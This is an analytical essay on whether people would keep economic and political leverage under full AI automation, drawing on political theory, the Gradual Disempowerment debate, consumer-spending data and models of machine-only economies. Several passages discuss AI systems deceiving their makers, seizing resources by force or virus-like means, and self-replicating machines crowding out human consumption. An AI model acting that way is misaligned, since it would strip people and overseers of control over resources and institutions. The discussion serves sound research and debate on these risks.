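Governments would still depend on the public even if every company had all the customers it wanted. In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume was surprised at how easily a few people govern many. The governed have more force because they outnumber their rulers, so he concluded that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion." He thought this was as true of despots as of popular governments. A Roman emperor might force unarmed subjects to obey, he argued, but first had to persuade his guards to support him.

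Kingston University's *David Hume* summarizes several kinds of opinion that Hume distinguished. Opinion of interest is the belief that people generally benefit from having a government. Opinion of right to property is a belief about who is entitled to own things. Opinion of right to power is the belief that particular rulers are entitled to govern, which Hume connected with people's attachment to long-established governments. It is close to what people now call legitimacy, the belief among the governed and among officials that a government has the right to rule.

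In this account, people supply obedience, and governments rely on getting most of it without force. A tax office can pursue a few thousand people who won't pay, but it struggles to pursue several million. In 1990, millions of people in Britain refused or failed to pay the poll tax, a new flat-rate local tax. The courts could not keep up, there was a riot in London, and the government announced the following year that it would replace the tax.

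The essay makes two different claims, though, about whom a ruler has to persuade. If he needs ordinary people to comply, a very large number of them have leverage because they can refuse. If he needs only his guards, the guards have the leverage, and ordinary people benefit to the extent that the guards come from their families, share their opinions and hesitate to fire on them.

### Votes in place of revolution

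In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) think the threat of revolt helped bring democracy to the West. They ask why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people who would use it to tax them, when the elites could have handed out money and kept power.

Their answer is that the poor would not have trusted the elite to keep paying. Suppose the poor can organize a revolt in about one year out of ten, perhaps during a bad recession or after a lost war. The elite might then offer each family $1,000 a year forever. But the poor know that by next year the danger will have passed and the elite will have no reason to pay, so the offer is really worth one payment and may not prevent a revolution. The vote is more convincing because it lets the poor set taxes themselves in the quiet years instead of relying on a promise. In this account the many supply restraint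 by leaving the elite most of what it has, and in return they receive votes and later redistribution.

Oddly, the model implies that the elite may not need to share power where workers are so well organized that they can threaten revolt nearly all the time. The elite has to keep paying these workers, so its promises are believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had a strong socialist movement, introduced social insurance in the 1880s, decades before it became a full democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the paper. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) awarded them and Simon Johnson the economics prize for studies of how institutions form and affect prosperity.

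There is decent historical evidence that fear played a part. Earl Grey, the prime minister who carried Britain's Reform Act of 1832 after two years of riots, told Parliament that he wanted reform to prevent the need for revolution. The economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen later found that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions had broken out elsewhere. But the 1832 act mainly helped middle-class men, and few of the rioting laborers could vote afterwards. Fear may also not have been the elite's only motive. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that part of Britain's elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians would then have to spend more on public services such as sanitation and less on favors.

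### The coalition a ruler has to keep

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out a theory of both dictatorships and democracies. They assume that leaders mostly want to stay in office. To do so, a leader has to satisfy a winning coalition, the supporters whose backing is enough to keep him there. He chooses them from a larger group, the selectorate, which includes everyone with some formal say in who leads. In a democracy, the selectorate is roughly the electorate, and the coalition is the voters needed to win. In a one-party state, the coalition might be a few hundred officers and officials.

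The size of a leader's coalition determines how he spends money. Suppose he has $1 billion to spare. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each of them $1 million. If he needs 10 million, he has only $100 for each, and most of them would probably rather have clean water or a working hospital. So he builds those things, and people outside the coalition can use them too. On this theory, democratic leaders provide better public services because they need too many supporters to bribe them all, not necessarily because they are kinder.

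A supporter's bargaining power also depends on how easily the leader can find a replacement. If he needs 1,000 supporters and can choose from several million party members, each supporter settles for less because he knows that plenty of others would take his place. Mill owners who could bring in strikebreakers had a similar advantage over their workers. Here the many are needed as members of the leader's coalition, and they do well only if he cannot survive without a large number of them.

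The evidence for the theory is mixed. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that countries with larger coalitions had better public services and faster growth. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone objected in 2008 that the statistical method did not properly separate coalition size from other features of democracy, and that most of the results disappeared when they corrected for this. It is hard to find countries where a leader needs millions of supporters but which are undemocratic in other ways, so data on existing governments may not settle the question.

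### What would have to stay true

A ruler can need obedience, restraint and political support all at once. A king may need his guards to follow orders, his poorer subjects not to storm the palace and a few dozen nobles to keep backing him. But the three theories differ on whom the ruler has to keep content, from a small elite to nearly everyone, and full automation could affect each group differently.

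The argument that firms will still need customers holds under full automation only if firms depend on spending by the general public that rich owners and machines could not replace. Owners would also have to gain more from keeping the public solvent than they gave up in taxes or wages. This condition becomes hard to meet as machines get cheaper, because the money people spend would have come from the owners in the first place. No single firm has a reason to bear the cost, so a government would have to make all of them contribute.

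The argument about consent holds only if governments still rely on people for enforcement and administration, or at least find mass disobedience too difficult to suppress. Relying on a few thousand technicians would not be enough unless those technicians sided with everyone else. People would also have to be able to organize a revolt that could succeed, even though strikes would no longer hurt the government. Where the public has influence through elections, leaders would still have to need votes to stay in office, even after the threat of revolt that helped win the right to vote had gone.

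## The view that all these roles weaken together

The roles that people might keep also protect one another, so losing one may make the others harder to keep. Voters can make companies share their profits, and people with money of their own can pay for newspapers and lawsuits that hold a government to account. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues develop this idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a version of which appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system trying to seize power. Companies, officials and ordinary users would hand over one task after another because a machine did it better or more cheaply, and institutions would need people a little less each time.

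### Why institutions have served people so far

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which people keep institutions working for them. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. It also happens without anyone intending it, because an institution that can't run without people has to keep enough of them alive, skilled and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that governments' dependence on people may matter even more than elections do. This dependence is hard to notice because every society so far has had it.

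In the economy, this dependence means people mostly produce things for other people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for more than a century. A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, truck drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and she can pay because somebody wants her work. If AI does that work instead, her tastes stop influencing what gets produced unless she has another source of money. AI systems would also take over decisions about hiring, suppliers and investment, since a company that waited for a person to approve each one would fall behind. The change could begin before AI can do the work, because few people would train for years in a skill they expected AI to have soon.

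People could lose influence this way while getting richer. Suppose an economy grows a hundredfold and the share of income that people control falls from 100% to 5%. They have five times as much to spend as before, but AI systems direct the other 95%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can't meet their basic needs. That could happen in this example because the supply of land and energy would not grow a hundredfold, and people would be bidding for both against buyers with nineteen times as much money.

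Culture has benefited people less reliably. Kulveit and colleagues think of ideas, habits and values as competing to spread, with some spreading despite the harm they do. But a creed that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited the damage. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, a creed could keep spreading without healthy human communities. AI companions can also offer more patience and affection than most people get from one another. This is a problem for the prediction of a large relational sector, because a preference for a human nurse or singer is itself part of culture, and children who grow up with AI tutors and friends may never acquire it.

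*Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people might not feel such a change as a loss, because culture also shapes the preferences by which they judge it. A worker notices when her wages stop, but she may not notice that culture has changed what she wants. This may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, because people could be content after either a harmless change or a harmful one.

Under full automation, the state would need taxpayers, soldiers and officials much less. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and surveillance and autonomous weapons could replace much of the army and police. AI systems could also draft laws and help decide cases. People might still vote, but ministers would ask AI which laws to pass, and citizens might need AI to explain the laws.

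*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the argument's assumption that institutions serve people reasonably well today. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions satisfy people's wishes to some degree. If a country's institutions already do this poorly, its people have less to lose, but they also start with less power to prevent further losses.

### How one loss speeds up another

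Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections that might let a healthy government correct a bad economy, or an angry public correct a bad government, can also spread harm from one part of society to another. For decades, for example, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes toward smoking.

For example, suppose a government that will later depend on taxes from AI companies starts by collecting $80 billion from people, through their wages and spending, and $20 billion from companies. It considers banning AI products designed to keep users hooked for hours. The ban would make people healthier and more productive, so they would pay 5% more tax, or $4 billion. Tax revenue from companies would fall by 10%, or $2 billion. Protecting consumers would therefore also bring the government an extra $2 billion overall.

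Now suppose machines do most of the work, and the government collects $10 billion from people and $90 billion from companies. The same ban brings in an extra $0.5 billion and costs $9 billion. Voters may still want the ban and the government may still pass it, but the treasury now has a reason to oppose it. The companies also have more money for lobbying, and they run the products through which many voters get their news. If the ban fails, people spend more time with those products, the companies grow, and the government depends even more on their taxes.

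Redistribution would soften the loss of wages, but a state that taxes AI companies and sends everyone a check might not depend on the people it pays. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that citizens would then lose what economic leverage they had over the state, and the state would gain economic leverage over them. Similarly, if the government were given more power over media to protect people from manipulation, officials could use that power to protect themselves from criticism.

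These losses might also be hard to reverse. As *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarizes it, Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a chain in which people delegate to AI because it is faster, lose the abilities they stop using, and then find it harder to resist. A town that closed its only nursing school could reopen the building fairly quickly, but it would also need experienced nurses to teach there.

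The tax example shows how governments' incentives could change, but not how strongly governments would respond. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how much influence people would lose at each step, but they propose measuring it, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They recommend limits on AI's autonomy and new taxes on its revenue, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would try to get around them and countries that adopted them might fall behind countries that didn't.

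### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, explain the loss of leverage more simply. They think powerful organizations look after people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect who stays in power, through votes or threats of revolt. Silicon Valley companies, for example, have offered employees free gourmet meals and even done their laundry, because they needed skills that few people had. When AI has those skills, companies have no reason to employ these people or offer them perks.

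Drago and Laine compare AI with oil. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its schools without losing much income, and they expect governments that live on AI revenue to face the same temptation. They expect it to be stronger with AI, because oil runs out and people still have to pump it. Resource-rich states have varied widely in how they treat their people, however, so the comparison doesn't make neglect inevitable. Drago and Laine suggest that a warning sign would be governments relying on AI companies for revenue as heavily as oil states rely on oil. For comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

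Drago and Laine accept that most parents would prefer a human teacher, but they question whether people would still be paid to do jobs such as teaching. Parents without wages couldn't afford the fees, and a government that no longer needed skilled workers would have less reason to fund schools.

The comparison with oil is weaker for the companies that make AI. An oilfield keeps most of its value when someone else finds another, but an AI model can become nearly worthless when a rival releases a better one. Competition might therefore pass much of the gain on to the companies and people who use AI. A government could still tax those gains wherever they ended up, so its incentives would not depend on one company keeping a monopoly.

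Drago and Laine argue that ministers and executives, who may remain in charge, would stop investing in the public once they no longer benefit from it. They therefore want to keep human work central to the economy and strengthen democratic institutions, so that people in power still have reasons to invest in the public. Kulveit and colleagues think competition and cultural change could also take control of institutions away from the ministers and executives who run them. If they are right, Drago and Laine's remedies would not be enough.

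*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier version of part of the series, argues that AI which replaces labor would make existing powers more effective and more entrenched. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work.) *Gradual Disempowerment* cites an opposing argument by Beren Millidge, that English landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and political connections but lost ground to entrepreneurs who built factories. Both arguments could be partly right, because being rich could matter more than ever even if today's rich don't stay rich.

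### The reply that owners would keep control

The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post by a writer other participants call Tom. He agrees that people would stop earning wages but denies that humans as a whole would therefore lose control of the economy. If AI systems own nothing, every dollar they earn belongs to a human owner.

Suppose an economy's total income is $100, with $60 from wages and $40 from capital. Automation then raises total income to $1,000, all of it from capital. Humans receive all the income both before and after. But a family that owns no capital loses its entire income, while a family that owns a lot becomes far richer. Tom concludes that economic power would become extremely concentrated, but some humans would still have it.

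Tom thinks this would hold even if AI systems earned wages. Owners can copy an AI system whenever its pay exceeds the cost of its computing power, so competition would push its pay down to that cost and leave it nothing to save. Governments could also tax any savings. One of the paper's co-authors answered that, by the same reasoning, monkeys would have had nothing to fear from humans who lived at subsistence. Some companies earn more than their costs despite competition, reinvest the difference and come to dominate a market. Tom conceded that AI pay probably wouldn't fall all the way to cost, but expects it to come close.

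Tom argues that if humans had the money, they would also steer culture. AI systems might make nearly every film, but humans would decide which ones to pay for. People who fell for addictive or harmful material would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Owners would use AI advisers, which could warn them if they were about to lose control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so he thinks their leaders could probably agree on limits.

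All of this assumes that AI does what its owners want and tells them the truth. Tom thinks AI systems that secretly pursued other goals could cause a catastrophe, but he regards that as a separate danger that people already study. Leaving that danger aside, he guesses that a small group is about ten times more likely to gain an extreme amount of power than humanity as a whole is to lose power.

### Whether the owners could lose control too

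Kulveit replied that ownership works only while a government enforces it. Tom wondered why that would matter more than it does now, since people already rely on the state to protect their property. Another participant, answering on Kulveit's behalf, said that wages limit the harm theft can do. Someone with a job who loses her savings can start again, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Under full automation, almost everyone would be in the pensioner's position. David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, also discusses how property rights could erode in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*.

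This answer is convincing about small shareholders but less so about the richest owners, who might control the machines that enforce property law or have close ties to the people who control them. Participants in the same thread discussed rules that kept most Americans and Canadians from investing in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic while they were private. Tom pointed out that such rules favor the humans who are allowed to invest, which again suggests concentration.

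Kulveit also doubts that formal control amounts to real control. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer has much say over what it collects or how the government spends the money. Kulveit thinks the leaders of large institutions already, to some extent, serve the organization more than they direct it. If a government's AI systems are loyal to the state as a whole, he argues, officials could end up approving decisions that they don't really make. If the systems are loyal to the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, which other officials and citizens would probably resist.

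A commenter objected that the English kings' loss of power was more like a violent takeover than a gradual decline. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne after he tried to rule against Parliament. The commenter agreed that persuasion played some part, since aristocrats read commoners who argued for reform. But entertaining writers were scarce, so the French court tolerated Voltaire's opinions. If AI made engaging writing nearly free, people who wanted humans to stay in charge could compete even if they spent only 1% as much as the other side.

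On culture, Kulveit thinks Tom relies too much on what consumers want, because culture influences what they want. His example is anonymous political accounts whose owners have very little money but affect the opinions of some of the richest people in the world. Tom answered that humans would own the AI systems that made culture. But an owner may care only about profit, as many media companies do now, and sell whatever holds people's attention. This weakens the case for Tom's hope that people will copy those who flourish, though it doesn't show that the owners would lose their money.

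Good advice might not save the owners either. The researcher Steve Byrnes pointed out, in a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, that the Venezuelan president Hugo Chávez could have consulted excellent economists about price controls and adopted the controls anyway. One of the paper's co-authors imagined an owner who would rather be rich and powerful for a century and then let his AI do as it likes with his property. If enough owners made that choice, the others might have to do the same to keep up. Owners might also fail to agree on limits because each wants a larger share of the gains from cooperating.

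Another commenter asked the critics' most difficult question, which is how shareholders would lose their purchasing power if humans owned companies that AI ran entirely. Investors today often know little about what their companies are doing, yet they still receive dividends. The commenter thought humans would probably keep control if AI did not seriously deceive its makers, did not gain strong property rights too early and did not operate during a world war. A co-author mostly agreed that these conditions matter and expected the one about property rights to fail first.

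Cultural change could also reduce human income by leading to AI rights. People who love their AI companions might campaign for them to own property, and once AI systems could own things, Tom's argument that all income goes to humans would no longer hold. He sees no reason why competition would force anyone to grant such rights, because an owner can let an AI run a business without giving it the profits. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether people would choose to let AI systems own property, and nobody has much evidence about that.

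Kulveit broadened his criticism in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), accusing economists of changing a few numbers in their models while assuming that society's basic structure stays the same. Property law is a fair example, since Tom's reply depends on it surviving an enormous change in who does the work. But an institution that could fail won't necessarily do so. Zvi Mowshowitz goes much further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He treats disempowerment as the default even if AI obeys its users, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. The arguments for total disempowerment still lack a detailed account of how the richest and best-informed owners would lose everything. Tom tried to write one, in which there are about twenty leading AI companies and people adopt ideologies that excuse handing resources to machines, and found it coherent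 but unlikely.

### What ordinary people would have left

Neither side expects most people to keep much leverage. On either account, a former bus driver with no shares could gain nothing by refusing to work. Both accounts are also compatible with Restrepo's model, in which labor's share of income approaches zero, and with a government that stops depending on taxes from wages. They differ over whether a few thousand or a few million owners could still get concessions from one another, as Tom expects, or might eventually lose that ability too, as Kulveit argues.

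Her standard of living could still be very different. Tom thinks it would be cheap for a rich society to support everyone alive today. Human owners might do so out of kindness, or because some of those people were their relatives and friends. One of the paper's co-authors replied that some owners and governments might come to prefer other uses for the resources. A low cost makes support easier to justify, but it gives people no bargaining power because they can't threaten to withhold it.

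Matthew Barnett, in a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, questioned whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be bad. He compared it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. The comparison is reasonable where people stay safe and comfortable. But former aristocrats could still work, vote and rely on the same courts as everyone else, while a population that nobody needed might not keep those protections.

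To make people less dependent on annual benefits, Tom suggests that the government use taxes on AI to give everyone capital. People would have to invest it and could spend only the returns. This is close to Imas's proposal for a fund whose stakes nobody can sell. Politicians would not have to vote for this income each year, but they could still repeal the law that protected it.

The chance of winning such protections may depend on when people ask for them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that could slow it. He expects people to organize and fight over AI before or during its spread, partly because they anticipate what it might do to them. This is a serious objection to any forecast in which the public loses its influence without resisting. But strikes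 and tax revolts work best while employers and governments still need workers and taxpayers, so a movement that waits until full automation may have little labor or tax money left to withhold.

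## Could demand come from a few owners, or from machines?

If the public had less to spend, the owners of the machines could buy more for themselves or pay for more data centers, factories and rockets. AI agents might also buy things, but this would increase sales only if they spent money that people would not otherwise have spent.

### Savings that pay for factories

When an owner saves a dollar, somebody else usually spends it. If she buys new shares in a power company instead of groceries, the company can use the money to order turbines. Economists count both groceries and turbines as final demand, which includes purchases for consumption or investment but not inputs used up in making something else for sale.

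In an economy that produces $100 of goods and services, workers might buy $60 worth, owners might buy $25, and firms might invest $15. After automation, workers can afford only $5. If owners raise their purchases to $35 and put $60 into new machines, spending still adds up to $100. Grocers in ordinary towns lose most of their customers, but the grocers' shareholders can invest in turbines instead.

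Heavy saving also lowers interest rates, which encourages firms to invest. A factory that would earn 4% a year is worth building with a loan at 3%, but not with one at 5%.

Imas told Patel that demand would collapse only if owners reached a hard limit on what they wanted to buy and did not invest the rest. Patel thought it would be crazy for owners who had human-level AI not to build more data centers to run it. Trammell told Imas that the conditions for demand collapse were very implausible, and Imas replied that this was the point of his essay on the subject. The two conditions also work against each other. Imas argued that if investments pay badly, rich people have less reason to save and will consume more.

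The evidence that people stop wanting things is weaker than it looks. Imas cites the economist Luis Garicano's example of artificial light, whose real price fell by a factor of about 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, while people's use of it grew by much less. A reader of Imas's essay put the growth in use per person at about 13,000-fold. If both figures are right, spending on light fell by only about two-thirds, and people could spend the savings on something else.

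Investment can't replace consumption forever unless somebody wants what it produces or wants to keep building for its own sake. Some rich people seem to want to keep building. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend his share, but prefers to have it build data centers. Elon Musk talks about launching cargo from the moon with electromagnetic tracks. Trammell added that people compete for political and religious influence, where each side may always want more than its rivals, and that some philanthropists would pay to create as many happy beings as possible. People with such aims could end up with a growing share of wealth because they would save more than others.

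Demand could still collapse only if owners had all they wanted, ran out of worthwhile investments, and faced a floor on interest rates. The floor exists because people can hold cash. If the best available project would turn $100 into $97 after a year, a firm would borrow to build it only if the lender accepted $97 back. Savers would rather keep the $100 in a safe. Central banks in Europe and Japan pushed rates below zero in the 2010s, but only slightly.

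Worthwhile investments could be scarce even if machines were very productive. Trammell imagines a robot that can turn into 100 robots in a year. If the price of a robot falls by 99% that year, the 100 robots are worth no more than the original was at the start. Their owner might then prefer to spend the money on a holiday or on hiring a violinist, so low returns alone would not reduce demand. A slump lasting a few years seems easier to imagine than a permanent collapse, because workers could lose their pay well before owners found other uses for the money.

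### How much the rich already buy

American companies already depend heavily on well-off customers, though some estimates of how heavily are twice as high as others. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) gave the best-known estimate, by Mark Zandi, the chief economist of Moody's Analytics. Moody's later lowered it to allow for taxes, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

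| Estimate | Top 10%'s share of consumer spending | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's, before allowing for taxes | 49.2% (mid-2025) | Just over a third, about 30 years ago |
| Moody's, revised | 45.8% (2025) | – |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics survey | 22.9% (2024) | 23.5% (2014) |
| Government estimate combining the survey with national accounts | 25.7% (2023) | 26.3% (2000) |

Moody's estimates what each income group spends without observing purchases. Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, explains that Moody's uses Federal Reserve data on wealth and financial flows to estimate how much each group saves. It then subtracts this from the group's disposable income and counts the rest as spending, so any error in the saving estimate becomes an error in the spending estimate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks households directly, but its survey captures less than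 60% of the consumer spending in the national accounts, partly because it leaves out things such as health care that employers pay for. Rich households are also the most reluctant to answer.

Antoine Levy, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to the higher estimates of the top 10%'s share of spending. By most estimates, this group receives 30% to 37% of income after taxes and benefits, and it saves more of that income than other people do, so its share of spending should be lower. Levy's argument and the surveys together suggest a true share between a quarter and a third. Zandi said he "wouldn't die on the hill" of the 45% figure, but he would strongly defend the claim that the share has risen a lot over 30 years.

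The rise in top earners' share of spending is itself disputed. Hoham and Yang, in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, adapted Moody's method and found that the richest fifth of earners accounted for 53% of spending in the 1990s and 57% since 2020. Liebergen (2026), in *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing*, reports newer data that suggest the opposite, although economists warn that borrowing may be hiding how poorer households are doing.

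Hoham and Yang also simulated economic shocks in the United States of 2022 and in a version based on the less concentrated economy of 1998. Total consumption fell less in the more concentrated economy when they raised unemployment from 4% to 6%, but fell more when they cut the return on assets from 4% to zero. Both differences were small, but they suggest that as spending concentrates among the wealthy, companies lose less when workers stop being paid.

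In 2005, Ajay Kapur and his colleagues at Citigroup made a stronger version of this argument in a note to the bank's clients about what they called "plutonomy." They argued that in the United States, Britain and Canada the rich drove economic growth and consumed much of what it produced, so it was a mistake to think about an average consumer. Expensive oil, for example, would hurt most households without reducing total spending much. They recommended shares in luxury goods companies. In 2006 they warned that the trend might provoke a political backlash, since the poor still had as many votes as the rich.

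Companies cater to people who have money to spend. Newsmax's *Spending Divide Between Rich & Budget Shoppers Grows* (2026) describes airlines that increasingly make their profits from premium seats. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said poorer consumers were struggling and added, "We fortunately do not live there." But PepsiCo cut the price of some snacks by up to 15% after shoppers objected to repeated increases. Ordinary customers can still win concessions from a company that sells mainly to them, as long as they have money to spend elsewhere.

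These figures are only a rough guide to full automation, because the top 10% of earners includes many surgeons, lawyers and managers who live mostly on their pay and would lose it along with everyone else. The relevant figure is how much the owners of machines would buy once these people had stopped earning too, and household surveys can't measure that.

### What it would mean for a machine to be a customer

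In *When AIs become consumers*, Rushkoff (2025) describes a future that he thinks some technology billionaires want. AI agents would earn cryptocurrency by working for companies and spend it on energy, memory and processing power. Businesses would then have trillions of artificial customers in place of a few billion human ones.

Most purchases by AI agents would not replace human customers. Suppose a shoe company pays an AI agent $10 to design an advertisement, and the agent spends $8 on computing power. The company has to recover that $10 by selling shoes. If nobody buys them, it stops ordering advertisements and the agent stops buying computing power. The same would be true if many more agents traded with one another along the way, because none of them would be a final buyer.

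An agent that shops for a person doesn't add a final buyer either. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting American users buy from sellers on Etsy, an online marketplace, inside ChatGPT. The user confirms the order and pays with her own money, much of which she would probably have spent anyway. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) calls such an agent a proxy consumer. Hadfield and Koh worry that it will sometimes buy the wrong thing because people can't describe everything they want. If millions of agents made the same mistake, such as favoring one marketplace, prices would no longer reflect what people wanted.

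Shopping agents could also strengthen their users' bargaining position, though only for users who have money to spend. An agent can check every supermarket's prices in seconds, which makes it easier for a family to switch stores. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Shota Ichihashi and Alex Smolin in which an AI adviser shapes its recommendations to push down a monopolist's price. In principle, agents could also organize a boycott among people who would never have joined one themselves.

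A machine would replace human customers only if it owned money and spent it for its own ends. Patel and Trammell discussed a von Neumann probe, a hypothetical spacecraft that builds copies of itself. Trammell pointed out that GDP counts only consumption and investment, so how the probe appears in the figures depends on whether we recognize it as a person who owns itself. If a billionaire owns the probe, its copies are part of the billionaire's investment.

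There are few good figures on how much AI agents spend, but the known examples in real markets mostly involve people or firms spending money through software. In 2025, Anthropic let its AI model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claude chose what to order from wholesalers and set the prices. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost. Claude bought the stock with Anthropic's money, and most of the customers were Anthropic's employees.

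The closest thing to AI agents trading for themselves comes from simulations. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) put groups of six AI agents in small artificial worlds. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day to keep running and could earn more by solving cybersecurity problems. It dropped out when its energy ran out. In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers to one another, often to keep another agent running, although two of the worlds had no transfers.

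In four further worlds, Zhang and Shang made running out of energy have no effect. Agents made one transfer in total, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy mattered. Removing the instruction to survive made much less difference to transfers when agents still used up energy. So AI agents can exchange resources when resources affect what they can do next. But Zhang and Shang decided that agents needed energy and gave them the means to send it, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would want to buy anything in a real market.

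### Whether an AI can own property

No country is known to let an AI system own property in its own name. In the United States, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a legal person.

People have still tried to give money to AI systems. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media, and admirers later sent it cryptocurrency worth far more. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, managed the wallet. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues that American law might allow a company run by an AI system to have no human owner. A person would set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow the system's decisions and then withdraw as its only member. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this.

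The last section's argument about AI rights depended on whether people would grant those rights out of affection for AI companions. Hadfield and Koh offer a more practical reason to grant them, because someone has to pay when an AI agent breaks a contract. A government could make a registered person liable for everything the agent does, but courts are usually reluctant to hold people liable for actions they could not have foreseen or prevented. The government could instead treat agents as legal persons, as it does corporations. Agents could then sue and be sued, and they would need assets of their own that a court could seize.

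This would not necessarily let agents keep what they earned. A corporation owns its offices and bank account, but its shareholders own the corporation and can take the profits. If the same applied to AI agents, their spending would still serve human owners. AI agents could replace human customers only if the law let them hold wealth that no human could claim. That would be a much bigger step than making them pay for damage.

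### Korinek's economy without people

Korinek (2018) asks in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* whether an economy could run if humans bought nothing. Economists normally say that people supply labor and consume, while machines supply capital services and absorb investment. Korinek instead describes both as supplying work and absorbing resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. He told the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business that although people consume food and machines absorb electricity, "the basic economic function is the same."

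In a simplified form, his model has two equations:

Y = F(A_h × L_h, A_m × L_m, T)

X_h + X_m = Y

Y is total output. L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine work, A_h and A_m are how productive each kind of work is, and F describes how they combine to produce output. T is a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. X_h and X_m are the output that humans and machines absorb, and they add up to Y. The second equation still holds if X_h is zero. A machine-only economy only needs machines to produce at least what it takes to keep them running.

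How machines affect people depends on how productive the machines are. A machine might need 8 units of output a year for power and repairs. If it produces 6, people have to supply the other 2, so each extra machine leaves less for them. If it produces 10, it has 2 left over, and five such machines can support a person who needs 10. Korinek calls this second case symbiotic. But the surplus could go into building more machines instead. A hundred machines would produce 1,000 units, use 800 to keep running and put the other 200 into expansion, so all the output would be used without any human customer.

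The division depends on who controls resources. Korinek lists ways machines could gain them within a market economy, such as starting with some property or accumulating it because they are more productive or more patient than people. Machines might also take resources outside the market, through superior intelligence or force. His example is a computer virus, which uses other people's computers without owning anything or being conscious.

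Korinek's result shows that such an economy is possible, not that it is likely. He told Darden that tech firms were the nearest thing to it so far, because they absorb growing amounts of resources to improve themselves. In 2018 they spent $20 billion on server farms alone. But human shareholders own those firms and expect to profit, so the firms are poor examples of machines spending for their own ends. The model does show that the economy could continue without human consumers, which is why Korinek suggests that governments might guarantee people a subsistence income or reserve some property for humans, especially if land and energy become scarce.

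Machines might absorb all output even if the law never let them own anything. Hadfield and Koh discuss a 2023 model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI can make either goods for people or copies of itself. Some machines are "mutants" that multiply faster than the others, and nobody can reliably tell them apart. The mutants take over, and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends heavily on the assumption that owners can't recognize the mutants. An investor whose machines kept making more machines and never paid a dividend would have a strong reason to investigate, though she might find out too late.

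### Taxing owners to pay their customers

The government could also keep the public buying by taxing the owners of machines and giving the money to everyone else. Imas thinks companies should worry about weak demand, because even a very efficient business fails if people can't afford its products. But owners as a group would lose by funding those customers through taxes, much as they would by keeping workers on after machines had become very cheap.

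Suppose an owner has $100 and controls all production. The government takes the $100 and gives it to people who spend it on his goods, which cost him $60 to make.

| | No tax and no sale | Tax and sale |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | $100 | $100 |
| Tax | $0 | −$100 |
| Sales | $0 | +$100 |
| Cost of making the goods | $0 | −$60 |
| Cash at the end | $100 | $40 |

He makes a $40 profit on the sale but is still $60 worse off. He has got his own money back, but he has used up $60 of energy, materials and machine time on goods that other people now have. If people spend only half the money with him, he gets back $50, pays $30 in costs and ends up $80 worse off.

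Cheaper production reduces the owner's loss but doesn't turn it into a gain. If the goods cost $1 to make, he loses $1. Using idle machines has a similar effect, because their owner has already paid for them and needs to cover only the extra energy and materials. Government borrowing doesn't avoid the loss either. If the government borrows the $100 from the owner instead of taxing him, he is lending his customers the money to buy from him. The government will eventually have to tax someone to repay him, and if only owners have income, it will have to tax owners.

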